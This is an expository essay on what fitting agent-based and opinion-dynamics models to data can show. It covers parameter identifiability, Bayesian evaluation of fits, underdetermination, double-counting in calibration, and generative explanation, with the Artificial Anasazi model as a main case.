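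Parameters can also trade off without cancelling exactly. Srikrishnan and Keller (2018), in *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, simulated a riverside settlement where people are more likely to abandon their homes after many recent floods or when neighbouring plots are empty. They generated 50 years of data on 100 plots from known parameter values, then tried to recover those values, once from the state of every plot and once from the yearly number of empty plots. The estimated sensitivities to floods and to neighbours had a correlation of −0.66, because people who care less about floods but more about their neighbours produce similar data.

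With only the yearly totals, the estimate of the sensitivity to floods stayed close to what the researchers had assumed beforehand. That assumption was centred on 19 and the true value was 20, so the estimate looks accurate even though the totals contributed little to it. Srikrishnan and Keller also fitted a model in which neighbours have no influence, and a higher estimated sensitivity to floods compensated for the missing influence. They found that totals can be insufficient to tell which of the two models is correct, even though the model had only four parameters and they knew that one of the two candidates was right. Adding up the data does not explain all of the difference between the results from the two kinds of data, because they used a different statistical formula for each.

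### End states that do not depend on the path

We can infer little from a population's settled state about how it got there. In the Deffuant model, opinions stop changing once everyone belongs to a cluster of people who agree and the clusters are more than ε apart. Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* that there are infinitely many such end states. If bounded confidence is at work and the population has settled, two clusters at 2 and 8 on the European unification scale imply that ε is less than 6, but we cannot tell from them where people started.

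In other models, such as the noisy voter model, only the overall shares stabilize. Feller calls a process regularly ergodic if the probability of each state approaches a fixed value that does not depend on the starting state. Very different rules can produce such processes with the same long-run shares.

Suppose parties A, B and C each have a third of the vote. In one country, voters move only from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, all at the same rate. In another, voters who leave a party are equally likely to join either of the other two. In both countries, each party gains as many voters as it loses, so the polls show three equal parties year after year.

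Suppose B stops its voters from leaving for C. In the country where voters rotate, B ends up with all the votes, because everyone eventually arrives there and nobody can leave. In the other country, B's voters can still leave for A, so B ends up with half the vote, A keeps its third and C falls to a sixth. The stable polls did not show this difference, but surveys that follow the same people would, because they record who moves where.

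A different problem arises when early events permanently affect the outcome. In Pólya's urn, the share of yes balls settles on a different value in each run. Two districts with the same rules and the same starting balls may end up at 70% and 20%. Carrella cites a theorem by Zhao (2011) that gives two conditions under which an estimate is sure to converge on the truth. One is that no two parameter settings produce the same output, and the other is that the summary statistics settle on the same values in every run. The urn violates the second. A researcher who studies a single country has a single run, so in a process like this they can learn very little about the parameters from the country's long-run average, however many years of data they have.

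### Outputs that barely respond

Even when every input gives a different output, the outputs can be too similar for real data to tell apart. Suppose disagreements shrink at a rate of 1.0 a year, so that after t years the average gap is exp(−t) times what it was. If half the pairs of people instead have a rate of 0.9 and half have a rate of 1.1, the average gap changes by at most 0.3% of the starting gap. If everyone's rate rises to 1.1, it changes by up to 3.5%. A survey accurate to within 1% would therefore detect the change in the average rate but not the difference between the two groups.

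The general version uses the shape of the misfit near the best-fitting parameter values. To a good approximation,

misfit = smallest misfit + ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …).

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are distances from the best fit along different combinations of parameters, such as their average or the difference between them. Each λ measures how much the fit worsens as the corresponding combination changes. If λ₁ is 10,000 and λ₂ is 1, then c₂ can change 100 times as much as c₁ for the same loss of fit. Physicists call a model sloppy if its λs are spread over many powers of ten, so that the data determine a few combinations precisely and barely constrain the rest.

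A sloppy model may still predict well, as long as the prediction depends on parameter combinations that the data constrain well. In the example, the modeller can safely predict next year's average gap even if the model is wrong about the two groups. Predictions become unreliable when they concern one group alone, or an intervention that affects only one group.

Adding up many small effects can also make different mechanisms look alike. Suppose a person's opinion is the sum of 100 small nudges. In one model, each nudge is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In another, each is equally likely to be any number between −1.73 and 1.73. In both models the nudges average zero and have a variance of 1, so the sum is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Only the nudges' average and variance still noticeably affect the sum's distribution. Feller argued that if people's incomes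 change at random, many different rules for those changes might similarly lead to the same overall distribution.

Physicists have a more striking example, which they call universality. At a fluid's critical point, the difference between liquid and vapour vanishes. Near that point, certain quantities follow the same mathematical laws as in some magnets that are about to lose their magnetism, even though the particles in the two materials interact quite differently. The laws match because most microscopic details have less and less effect as physicists average over larger and larger blocks of material. Only a few features still matter, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system. Some modellers defend simple models on the grounds that the omitted details may not matter. But nobody can infer a detail from a large-scale pattern that it does not affect.

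### Estimating a model from a nearly complete record

Much of the trouble so far comes from data that leave something out. Borile and colleagues asked how well estimation works when very little is missing and the model is correct. They generated data from a version of the Deffuant model in which a meeting succeeds, meaning that both people move closer together, with probability

1/(1 + exp(−ρ(ε − gap))).

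When the gap is exactly ε, a meeting succeeds half the time. The larger ρ is, the closer the rule is to the original one. The researchers assumed they knew everyone's starting opinion, who met whom and when, and whether each meeting succeeded. They then used maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Opinion surveys all record far less detail than this.

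When they knew μ, they could estimate ε very well. Even with only ten people, the average error was around 0.001, and it shrank as the record got longer. When they knew ε instead, their estimates of μ were consistently about 10 to 15% too high, so a true μ of 0.2 would come out at 0.22 or 0.23 on average.

Estimating μ is harder partly because the record contains only indirect evidence of it. Take the original rule with ε = 2, and suppose that three people hold opinions of 3.5, 4 and 6. The person at 6 first meets the one at 4, moves to 6 − 2μ, and then meets the person at 3.5. This second meeting succeeds only if the gap is now 2 or less, which requires μ to be at least 0.25. Its outcome therefore shows only whether μ is at least 0.25. Most meetings are even less informative, because they would have had the same outcome under a wide range of values.

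Borile and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the upward bias. Opinions change only after successful meetings, so only records with successes contain information about μ. Successes are more common when people have already moved closer together, which happens faster when μ is high, so the informative records tend to suggest a high value. The researchers add that the standard theorems about maximum likelihood do not apply, because μ affects which opinions are possible. The evidence for the bias itself comes from their simulations, since losing the theorems only removes a guarantee.

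When both parameters were unknown, the shape of the likelihood depended on their true values. In one of the two cases shown, the likelihood had a single peak, slightly off the true values. In the other, it had several local peaks connected by an almost level ridge. One peak was still the highest, so in principle there was a best estimate, but a computer search can stop at the wrong peak, and a little noise can change which one is highest.

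Borile and colleagues expect these problems to be worse for more complicated models and for data that contain only summary statistics. For exact equivalence, the point about summary statistics follows from logic alone, because two parameter settings that give every complete record the same probability also give every histogram computed from those records the same probability.

### How often modellers can recover parameters

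Carrella's tests suggest that the Deffuant model is not unusual. They cover 41 simulation models, 21 of them agent-based. Each test runs a model with known parameter values, treats the output as real data and applies nine estimation methods to recover the values. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 means the method did no better than always guessing the parameter's average value.

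In 10 of the 21 agent-based models, at least one parameter scored below 0.1 with every method. Carrella also used a looser cut-off of 0.3, the best score any method achieved on a model designed to be impossible to identify. By that standard, 14 of the 21 models had at least one parameter that no method could recover, and about a third of all their parameters failed.

The reasons varied between models. In a model of the Anasazi, an ancient people of the American Southwest, the birth rate and the age at which women stop having children both affect population growth, so the total population does not show which is responsible. In a model of Ebola, two parameters that describe a serum had such a large effect that they hid the effect of contact tracing. In a model of Covid-19, the share of people wearing N95 masks could vary only between 0 and 5%, too little to make a visible difference.

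Failing to tell mechanisms apart is not always a problem. If contact tracing hardly affects the course of a simulated epidemic, a health ministry that trusts the model may not need to know exactly how good its tracing is. But if the ministry wants to change a population's birth rate or the age until which women have children, it needs to know which of the two is making the population grow.

A segregated board in Schelling's model reveals little, but Carrella could recover all three parameters of an extended version by using 77 summary statistics instead of the final board alone. Using many statistics does not guarantee recovery, however. A model of a whole economy had 180, and six of its eight parameters still scored below 0.3.

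Another estimation method might succeed where all nine failed, but in most respects these results are optimistic. Carrella assumed, for example, that researchers could observe how much encouragement each employee in a company needs before adopting an innovation, which they normally cannot. Every test also fitted a model to data generated by that same model. The segregation model's parameters can be recovered if people choose where to live by its rules, but the tests provide no evidence that they do.

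## How much does a good fit support a mechanism?

Suppose a modeller simulates repulsion, gets two camps at opposite ends of the opinion scale, and then finds two such camps in a survey. Concluding that people repel each other would be a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Even if repulsion does lead to two extreme camps and such camps do exist, people may not repel each other, because argument exchange can lead to the same two camps.

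A misfit rules out a mechanism if the mechanism always produces the missing outcome. For example, if repulsion always produces two extreme camps and no such camps have formed, then people do not repel each other. But few models make an outcome certain, since most involve chance and parameters that nobody knows exactly. A misfit can therefore usually only make a mechanism less probable, and a fit can make it more probable but never proves it.

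### What a fit does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For two rival models A and B,

P(A | fit) = P(A) × P(fit | A) / [P(A) × P(fit | A) + P(B) × P(fit | B)].

P(A), the prior, is the probability, before anyone looks at the fit, that A is right. P(fit | A) is the probability of such a fit if A is right.

Suppose that either bounded confidence or repulsion produced the histogram of views on European unification with humps at 2 and 8, and that both are equally probable at first. If a histogram of this shape had a probability of 0.9 under bounded confidence and 0.8 under repulsion, observing it raises the probability of bounded confidence from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53. The fit adds hardly any support for bounded confidence, even though a modeller who never looked at repulsion could truthfully report that the observed pattern had a 90% chance under the model.

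Suppose people from the two camps meet and their views stay the same. This outcome has a probability of 0.9 under bounded confidence, where they ignore each other, and 0.1 under repulsion. If the two results are independent under each model, the probability of bounded confidence rises from 0.53 to 0.91.

The second result is so much stronger because 0.9 is nine times 0.1 but only slightly more than 0.8. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, not their size. Any exact set of answers from thousands of respondents is extremely improbable under every model, but if it had a probability of 0.0009 under one and 0.0008 under the other, the first model's probability would still end up at 0.53.

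All this assumes that one of the two models is right. *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification* warns that the model with the best fit may still be invalid. If argument exchange had produced the histogram, the probabilities of bounded confidence and repulsion would still add up to 1, and either could get a probability of 0.91 even though both are wrong.

### What else could the model have fitted?

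Psychologists often supported a theory by fitting its parameters to experimental results and showing how close the fit was. Roberts and Pashler (2000) argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that this was a mistake, because readers cannot judge a fit unless they also know how wide a range of results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of them was likely to occur.

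A good fit is weaker evidence for a model that could also have fit other outcomes. Jager and Amblard's repulsion model, for example, produces consensus, two camps, three groups or five groups, depending on two thresholds. Suppose these four outcomes are equally probable before anyone chooses the thresholds, and a rival model always produces two camps. If a survey then finds two camps, that result had a probability of 1/4 under the repulsion model and 1 under the rival. If the two models were equally probable before the survey, the repulsion model's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though both models fit perfectly once the modeller has set the thresholds.

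Counting parameters measures a model's flexibility only roughly. Preacher (2003), in *The Role of Model Complexity in the Evaluation of Structural Equation Models*, fitted statistical models to randomly generated correlations, with no true structure to find. Some models fitted these data better than others with the same number of free parameters because their equations had a different form. Limiting a parameter's range also affected how well a model fitted. Falk and Muthukrishna (2020), in *Parsimony in Model Selection*, call a model's tendency to fit a wide range of data, even nonsensical data, its fit propensity. So an opinion model with two parameters may well have a higher fit propensity than one with three.

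A good fit also supports a mechanism more when the data are precise. If only 50 people answer the unification question, each of the eleven answers gets four or five responses on average. Chance often changes a count that small by two, so a dip between two humps could easily be an accident. The survey would add little support even for a model that can only produce two humps, because the data would also be compatible with one broad hump.

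The third piece of information is which results people could reasonably have expected. A theory that predicts a straight-line increase but allows any slope will fit most steady increases. Roberts and Pashler also point out, as Preacher recounts, that a line fitted to half the data will very probably fit the other half, so keeping some data back for a test doesn't make the test hard. In countries where opinions barely move from year to year, a model calibrated on one year's histogram will usually fit the next year's too.

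Roberts and Pashler went further and claimed that no psychological theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. This claim is harder to assess than their logical point because it depends on what counts as "mainly" and as "progress".

Rodgers and Rowe replied in 2002. According to Preacher, they describe a good fit as necessary but not sufficient and say that a good theory should first predict a few unsurprising results. Roberts and Pashler answered that "consistency of theory and data is meaningful only if inconsistency was plausible."

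In the bounded confidence example, fitting the histogram raised the probability of bounded confidence only from 0.5 to 0.53. A misfit would have lowered it to 0.33, because a misfit had a probability of 0.1 under bounded confidence and 0.2 under repulsion. Easy tests are worth running because a model may fail them, but passing one gives the model little support.

A common response to Roberts and Pashler is to report a model's flexibility alongside its fit, and statisticians have formal criteria that penalize flexibility. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, argues that this is not enough, because we can use a model's flexibility to judge whether a bad fit was possible, but not whether it was plausible. He proposes that researchers also specify a "data prior", which describes how plausible each outcome is before they consider the new data.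 They can then compare the range of outcomes the model predicts with the range that was plausible.

A model that allows any distribution of opinions except full consensus and a complete split could fail in principle, but European surveys almost never find either, so it was almost certain to fit. A model that allows everything except five peaks is much more likely to fail, because five peaks are common on political questions. Earlier surveys could supply the data prior, which is how plausible each distribution was before the data were collected. Researchers would need to write this prior down before they see the results, because afterwards they could easily persuade themselves that the actual outcome was surprising.

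Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Parker wants modellers to ask whether a simulation would have been unlikely to give its results if the hypothesis were false. She complains that many evaluations do little more than compare the output with the observations side by side.

One practical remedy is to publish the model versions that failed. *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, a 2026 study of how people search for objects on a screen, presents a sequence of models that successively adds mechanisms, parameter adjustments and strategies, so readers can see which versions failed and what each addition contributed. An opinion modeller could likewise start with averaging, then add a confidence bound, then repulsion. This would show whether repulsion was necessary within that sequence, but not whether argument exchange would have fit the data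 equally well.

### Can anyone verify a simulation?

Earth scientists had a harsher version of this debate. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that it is impossible to verify (establish as true) or validate a numerical model of a natural system, because natural systems are never closed and a model's results are never unique to that model.

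A system is open if things outside it can affect it. Someone who models groundwater cannot measure all the rock between the boreholes or every source of water, so the model has to rely on assumptions about them. Two wrong assumptions can cancel each other out and leave a good fit. Societies are open too. A model of opinions in one country may leave out foreign news, migration or a scandal partway through the period, and calibrating the confidence bound can compensate for the omission.

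Oreskes and colleagues accepted that agreement between predictions and observations can confirm a model, but only partially. They thought that modellers could evaluate models only relative to one another, and that models are mainly useful as aids to thinking.

Rykiel (1996) found incompatible statements about validation in the literature on ecological models. Some researchers considered it essential, others thought it impossible, and a third group held that models can only be invalidated. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Engineers use "verification" for checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that this can be done with high confidence. They see validation, the comparison with the physical world, as the harder step. Oreskes and colleagues could agree with both claims.

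Their argument is not a reason to dismiss simulations in particular, because successful predictions cannot prove any general theory about the world true. Arnold (2018), in *Validation of Computer Simulations from a Kuhnian Perspective*, maintains that simulations have the same status as theories and need the same kind of empirical testing. That seems right, but non-unique results are still just as much of a problem for a model that researchers have compared with only one histogram.

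### Underdetermination

When a model fails to fit, it may be unclear which part of it is wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument well beyond physics. Robinson, Williams and colleagues give an everyday example in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*. Suppose people do worse at a game after drinking coffee. Many of us would keep the theory that coffee makes people alert and say that the game was a poor measure of alertness, because coffee also makes some people jittery.

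An assumption added to save a theory from conflicting data sometimes turns out to be right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory of gravity and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Gershman (2018) contrasts this with the ether, the medium through which light was supposed to travel. After Michelson and Morley's experiments seemed to contradict the ether theory, FitzGerald and Lorentz tried to save it by assuming an electrical effect of exactly the size needed to explain the results, but physicists eventually abandoned the ether.

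Arnold thinks philosophers exaggerate this difficulty, because scientists usually have good reasons to suspect some assumptions before others. If a simulation based on quantum mechanics fails, they look for a bug in the code before they doubt quantum mechanics. Their confidence in each assumption depends on how often it has worked.

Opinion modellers have much less evidence to rely on. If a repulsion model does not match a survey, the repulsion rule may be wrong, but so may the simulated social network or the assumption that respondents give their real views, and none of these has a track record like that of quantum mechanics. Arnold cites a 2009 review by Heath, Hill and Ciarallo, which found that 65% of the surveyed articles on agent-based models had not properly validated their models. Modellers have used bounded confidence since 2000, but frequent use counts as a track record only if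 the model has passed tests it could have failed.

Philosophers use the word underdetermination both for this problem and for the central problem of equifinality, that several theories fit the same evidence. In the second case, it matters a great deal whether more evidence could distinguish the theories. Only an intervention can distinguish Pólya's urn from the rival model with local biases, so the two would remain tied however many observations were collected.

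Other ties are temporary. *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary* describes one in research on visual working memory, which holds what we have just seen. In all-or-none models, a person either remembers an object or has no information about it, whereas in continuous resource models, memories vary in strength. The two kinds of model fitted two earlier experiments about equally well. In a further experiment, two variants of the resource model did better than all-or-none models with the same number of parameters and matching background assumptions. The researchers call this support provisional, but it came from a more informative experiment and did not require a new theory of memory.

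Researchers can at least see a tie between models they know about. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford worried about theories that nobody has thought of. He argued that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they knew when the evidence equally supported another that nobody had yet conceived. One example is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which the parts of the body give off particles that pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin failed to consider that parents and children might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford concluded from the frequency of such cases that scientists today are probably missing equally well-supported theories too.

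One reply is that many more people now look for alternatives, with better instruments and faster computers. Another is that Stanford's examples concern deep theories about things nobody could see, and a failure to imagine genes need not cast doubt on every modest claim about human behaviour.

Opinion dynamics gives little support to either reply. Mäs and Flache published their argument-exchange model only in 2013, almost fifty years after Abelson posed the puzzle of divided communities. People talk to each other openly, so the difficulty was not that the process was hidden.

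The Bayesian example can also include an unknown rival, with priors of 0.4 each for bounded confidence and repulsion and 0.2 for a mechanism that nobody has programmed. If this third mechanism predicts both the histogram and the result of the meeting as well as bounded confidence does, the final probabilities are 0.63 for bounded confidence, 0.06 for repulsion and 0.31 for the unknown mechanism. Bounded confidence is still about ten times as probable as repulsion, but 0.91 was too high as the probability that it is right. Both the 0.2 and the third mechanism's predictions are guesses, because nobody can calculate what a model predicts before someone has thought of it.

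### Using the same data twice

Modellers often calibrate a model to data and then cite its fit to the same data as evidence for the model. Critics call this double-counting, and climate scientists have argued about it for years. Climate modellers have to adjust parameters for processes, such as cloud formation, that are too small for their models to represent directly. If they adjust them until a model matches the observed twentieth-century warming, it is unclear whether the match is still evidence for the model.

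Many climate scientists have said that a good fit to the data used to calibrate a model doesn't support it, and that only separate data can confirm it. The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl disagreed in 2013. On their Bayesian account, calibration also tests hypotheses, because each combination of a model and its parameter values is a hypothesis, and the data support some of them more than others.

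Suppose that, before calibration, one in ten of model A's plausible parameter settings would match the record, compared with five in ten of model B's. If the two models were considered equally probable at the start and both match after calibration, B now has a probability of 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.83. It is valid here to use the same record both to choose B's parameter values and as evidence for B over A.

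Mathias Frisch replied in 2015 that a successful prediction can still confirm a model more strongly than a fit achieved by tuning. One reason for caution about tuned fits is that skilled modellers may be able to match the data whether or not the model has the processes right. Jeffrey Kiehl reported in 2007 that climate models which simulated the twentieth century differed by a factor of two in how strongly human activity had pushed the climate towards warming. Models with a weaker push tended to be more sensitive to it, so the two differences offset each other. A match with past warming therefore leaves the climate's sensitivity in doubt, although Kiehl's result does not show that anyone tuned the models to produce this offset.

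The two positions are closer than they look. Steele and Werndl's calculation needs the shares of settings that would have matched the data, and a modeller who reports only the final fit does not supply them. These shares are also hard to find if a single run takes weeks. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025), which also takes a Bayesian approach, illustrates the problem with adjusting a theory until something fits. Researchers test whether fruit improves digestion, find little, and then announce a theory about kumquats because kumquats happened to give a significant result. With enough fruits to choose from, some fruit would probably have done so by chance. The same result would be much better evidence if they had proposed the kumquat theory on independent grounds before running the study.

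Even an honest search for the best fit can lead to the wrong parameter values. In *Nice Graphs, Good R2, but Still a Poor Fit?*, Taatgen and van Rijn asked 16 students to alternate between reproducing a 2-second interval and a 3.1-second interval. During the experiment, they gradually changed the length that counted as correct for the longer interval. These changes also affected how long the students made the shorter one. They then simulated the students using the same memory model with two sets of parameter values, A and B.

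The researchers tuned version A in the usual way, by matching its average responses to the students'. It beat version B on three of four measures of fit and roughly tied on the fourth. But when they analysed how each response depended on earlier ones, A was far off. After hearing that their last short interval was too short, students made the next one 110 milliseconds longer. Version A added 487 milliseconds and version B added 170. A's memory of the intervals was also much too stable, and its exaggerated reactions to feedback made up for this in the averages.

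This is strong evidence against A, which could have matched the students' reactions but did not. It is weaker evidence for B, because Taatgen and van Rijn had chosen B's parameter values to match this same analysis. They acknowledge more generally that modellers can add a processing step whenever they need another 50 milliseconds, and that nobody counts such steps as parameters. They argue that the only way to prevent this is to require predictions before anyone collects the data.

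### Adequate for what?

Most of these disputes assume that the aim is to find out whether a model is true. Parker has argued, in work on climate models and in a general account from 2020, that modellers should ask whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Opinion models are known to be false in many respects, such as when they represent opinions as precise numbers or assume that people meet entirely at random. A fit cannot confirm that such a model is true, but it may support the claim that the model is good enough to forecast next year's distribution of opinions.

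Detailed quantitative predictions about one system may call for stricter standards than claims about how a whole class of systems generally behaves, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Parker. A simulation that puts two humps at 3 and 7 instead of 2 and 8 would forecast a survey poorly, but it might be good enough to show that a population can split without any extremists at the start. Showing that this is possible would not establish that the simulation explains an actual split.

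This view is also a more useful answer to Oreskes and colleagues, because a model can be adequate for a limited purpose even if nobody can ever verify it.

Modellers may choose a model's purpose after they see what the model can do. Almost any simulation is adequate for "exploring possibilities", so a good fit adds little support to the claim that a particular model is. Modellers should state the purpose in advance and make it specific enough that the model could fail to meet it.

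Some uses require a model to be right about only part of the mechanism. A government planning citizens' meetings needs a model that is right about how the two camps affect each other, but it doesn't need a realistic account of how often people meet or how they first formed their opinions. A good fit to the histogram is almost no evidence that a model is right about how the camps affect each other, because rival models that disagree about this also fit the histogram.

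## Does generating a pattern explain it?

A modeller who simulates the split over European unification usually wants to explain it, not just match the histogram. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, gave the best-known account of how a simulation could do this, with the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." He argued that to explain how a social pattern came about, researchers must show how individuals who interact locally could produce it. They do this by placing simulated agents in a suitable environment, giving them simple rules and seeing whether the pattern forms.

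The motto states only a necessary condition for explanation. A model has generative sufficiency if its individual-level rules can produce the pattern, but Epstein considers such rules only a "candidate explanation", and perhaps a weak one. His example is Barnsley's fern, a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing picture of a black spleenwort fern. It draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a bit of root, then more of the tip, which is not how a real fern grows.

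Epstein expected that different rules would sometimes fit the macro-level data equally well. He wrote that researchers would then have to find out which rules are more plausible for individuals, perhaps in a psychology laboratory. For models that involve chance, he also suggested running each set of rules many times and checking where the real history falls among the simulated ones. In his view, rules that put it near the average explain more than rules that make it a rare exception. Researchers cannot use this comparison to choose between two sets of rules that both put the real history near the average.

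In 1999, Epstein thought that most of the social sciences would be lucky to have the problem of choosing between mechanisms that generate the same pattern, because they had hardly any generative accounts, though opinion dynamics now has many. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) sets out his programme of searching for rules automatically, which keeps the same standard of explanation.

Marchionni and Ylikoski, in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, think that even the necessary condition is too strong, since social scientists presumably explained some things before they had simulations. Epstein partly answers this by noting that growing a pattern does not require a computer; Schelling first moved his agents by hand. Epstein also applies the motto only to how patterns form. A proof that nobody would gain by being the only one to change their behaviour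 may explain why a pattern persists, but not how people arrived at it.

The bigger problem is whether generating a pattern is sufficient to explain it. León Medina (2017), in *Analytical Sociology and Agent-Based Modeling*, examines this problem for analytical sociology, a field that tries to explain social facts by mechanisms and leave no black boxes. He argues that the field's current definition of a mechanism may encourage modellers to overlook the need to understand how the pattern is generated. For example, someone could run Jager and Amblard's repulsion model, get a central group between two extreme ones and report that repulsion explains all three. But they would not know why the central group survives unless they also worked out that people in the middle are pushed about equally from both sides. Macy and Flache made a similar point in 2009: "If you don't know how you grew it, you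 didn't explain it."

Even if we understand how a simulation works, we may not know whether the world works the same way. Both problems, understanding the simulation and knowing whether the world works like it, arise in the model that philosophers have argued about most.

### The Artificial Anasazi

The Anasazi, or Ancestral Puebloans, farmed maize in Long House Valley in northeastern Arizona until they left in about 1300. Archaeologists wanted to know whether a worsening environment was enough to explain their departure. They had estimates of how many households lived in the valley and where, and a reconstruction of water, drought and potential maize harvests for each hectare and year. Epstein and his colleagues placed simulated households where the real ones had lived in the year 800, let them respond to the reconstructed environment and compared the result with the archaeological record.

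Janssen (2009) later rebuilt the model in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*. By default, a household has five people, needs 800 kilograms of maize a year and can store maize for two years. It must live within 1,600 metres of its farm. When its plot no longer yields enough, it moves to the nearest available plot. A household can split between the ages of 16 and 30, giving the new household about a third of its maize, and it disappears at 30. A later extension, *Artificial Long House Valley*, replaces these uniform households with groups of individuals who differ in age and sex.

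The first version of the model got the main turning points right, including a crash around 1300, but it produced far too many households. In 2002, Axtell, Epstein and colleagues let households differ in traits such as when they split and died, let harvests vary more, and calibrated the model to the record. The fit improved, but the simulated population was still too large early on, and some households stayed after 1300, when the real valley was empty. The modellers inferred that the land could have supported a smaller population and that something else must have driven or drawn the last people away. They also wrote that their environmental account "goes a long way toward explaining this history."

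Janssen found that the good fit depended on two parameters that adjust the valley's carrying capacity, meaning the number of households it could feed. The model calculates a plot's basic harvest as

harvest = y × q × H,

where y is the yield for that type of land and that year's weather, q is the quality of the plot's soil and H is an adjustment that applies everywhere. The other parameter sets how much harvests vary. Calibration changed H from 1 to 0.56 and the variation from 0.1 to 0.4, according to *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*. In the main part of the valley, y is 684 kilograms in a normal year. At H = 1, a plot can therefore feed a household if q is at least 1.17, but at H = 0.56, q must be at least 2.09. Far fewer plots meet that standard, so the simulated population is smaller.

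Janssen also tested a version without households, in which the population always equalled the carrying capacity. Adding the households' behaviour improved the fit only modestly. The match with history is therefore good evidence that the population followed the food supply, but very weak evidence for any particular rule about when households split or where they moved. The rules may matter more for where people settled, since Janssen's comparison covers only the number of households.

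Other rules can also fit better than the original ones. Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, improved the fit by having households look for good soil and company instead of the nearest free plot. They consider the original rule falsified, but that conclusion is too strong because the rule that fits best may not be the one people followed.

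### Is it a causal explanation?

Grüne-Yanoff argued in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* (2009) that the Anasazi model does not causally explain the valley's history. He contrasted it with a simulated car crash, in which engineers divide the car into small cells, measure the properties of each and use well-confirmed laws of motion to calculate how the force travels. They can explain why the windscreen broke because they have separate evidence for the laws and the measurements.

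There is no such evidence for the households' rules. Grüne-Yanoff says their fit is weak evidence, because indefinitely many other rules would fit about as well, and nobody can observe the Anasazi. The modellers relied on studies of other farming peoples, but small-scale societies differ widely in how much they cooperate and share, which could affect who survives a famine. Experiments with living people would have the same weakness. The model also applies the same rules to settlers in an empty valley, people in a crowded one and a society in collapse, so researchers would have to test the rules in all these situations. Grüne-Yanoff argues that these experiments would reveal everything of interest, making the simulation superfluous.

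This last step goes too far. An experiment might establish how a family responds to a bad harvest without showing what happens to a whole valley over five centuries. Researchers would still need a simulation to work out the second from the first.

Epstein says the model is at least a candidate explanation. Grüne-Yanoff replies that two or three candidates would bring researchers closer to an explanation, but thousands would not, because nearly all the work of choosing between them would remain. This is a serious objection to treating each successful simulation as progress, but it is less convincing when all the candidates have something in common. If the population follows the food supply in a thousand versions of the model, those versions may support the role of food even though they do not show how families chose their farms.

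Grüne-Yanoff thinks that such simulations can offer, at most, potential functional explanations. These describe the jobs that parts of a system might do to produce its overall behaviour, but don't identify what actually does each job. His example is an early climate model whose simulated atmosphere became unstable after about four weeks. The modellers fixed this by assuming that the atmosphere loses no kinetic energy, although friction actually turns some of it into heat. The assumption represents a job that one or more real processes must do, which is to damp instability, but because it is false, it cannot be what keeps the real atmosphere stable.

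In his view, the Anasazi simulations do not yet meet even this standard, because nothing in them makes the last households leave. A rule that each emigrant leads others to leave would fill this gap but explain little, because it is too similar to the mass departure it is supposed to explain.

Corinna Elsenbroich replied in 2012 that Grüne-Yanoff asks too much of a causal explanation, because no social science could explain anything causally if researchers had to know every cause and step. Elsenbroich prefers the account that Machamer, Darden and Craver proposed in 2000, in which researchers explain something by identifying the entities involved and what they do. Sub-prime mortgage lending can help explain a financial crisis even if nobody can give the crisis's full causal history, and an agent-based model can likewise provide a partial causal explanation. Elsenbroich also rejects the comparison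 with the climate model, because the Anasazi modellers left things out but did not knowingly add a false assumption to improve the fit. However, they did cut the reconstructed harvests by 40% when they calibrated the 2002 version.

Elsenbroich is right that an explanation can be causal without being complete. But Grüne-Yanoff's main objection is that the evidence is missing. Even a partial explanation has to be right about the part it covers, and there are no records of how Anasazi families chose their farms, as there are of sub-prime lending. Elsenbroich shows that agent-based models can explain causally, but doesn't show that the Anasazi model does.

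### How something could have happened

A simulation can be useful without showing what actually happened. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, distinguishes three kinds of explanation:

- A how-actually explanation says that one thing happened because of another, under conditions that researchers know and have found to hold in the case at hand.
- A causal how-possibly explanation says that one thing could cause another under known conditions, which may or may not hold in the case at hand.
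- An epistemically opaque how-possibly explanation says that one thing could cause another, but researchers do not know under what conditions.

Šešelja thinks that highly simplified models usually start in the third group. One example is Kevin Zollman's model of scientists who choose between two hypotheses. Each scientist works on the hypothesis they believe is better and shares the results with their contacts. If everyone shares results with everyone else, a few misleading early results can lead the whole community to abandon the better hypothesis. If the scientists form a ring and each hears from only two others, these results spread more slowly and the community is more likely to choose correctly.

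At first, the model showed that too much communication could harm science, but not when. In 2017, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the effect occurs mainly when the hypotheses are almost equally good, the community is small and each round of research produces little data. The effect disappeared when other researchers changed some of the simplifying assumptions. Findings like these can turn an opaque explanation into a causal how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation would also require evidence that those conditions held in a real scientific community.

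By the same standard, Mäs and Flache made their argument-exchange model more informative by showing that it produces a split only when homophily is strong. To explain an actual split, they would also need evidence that homophily among real people is that strong.

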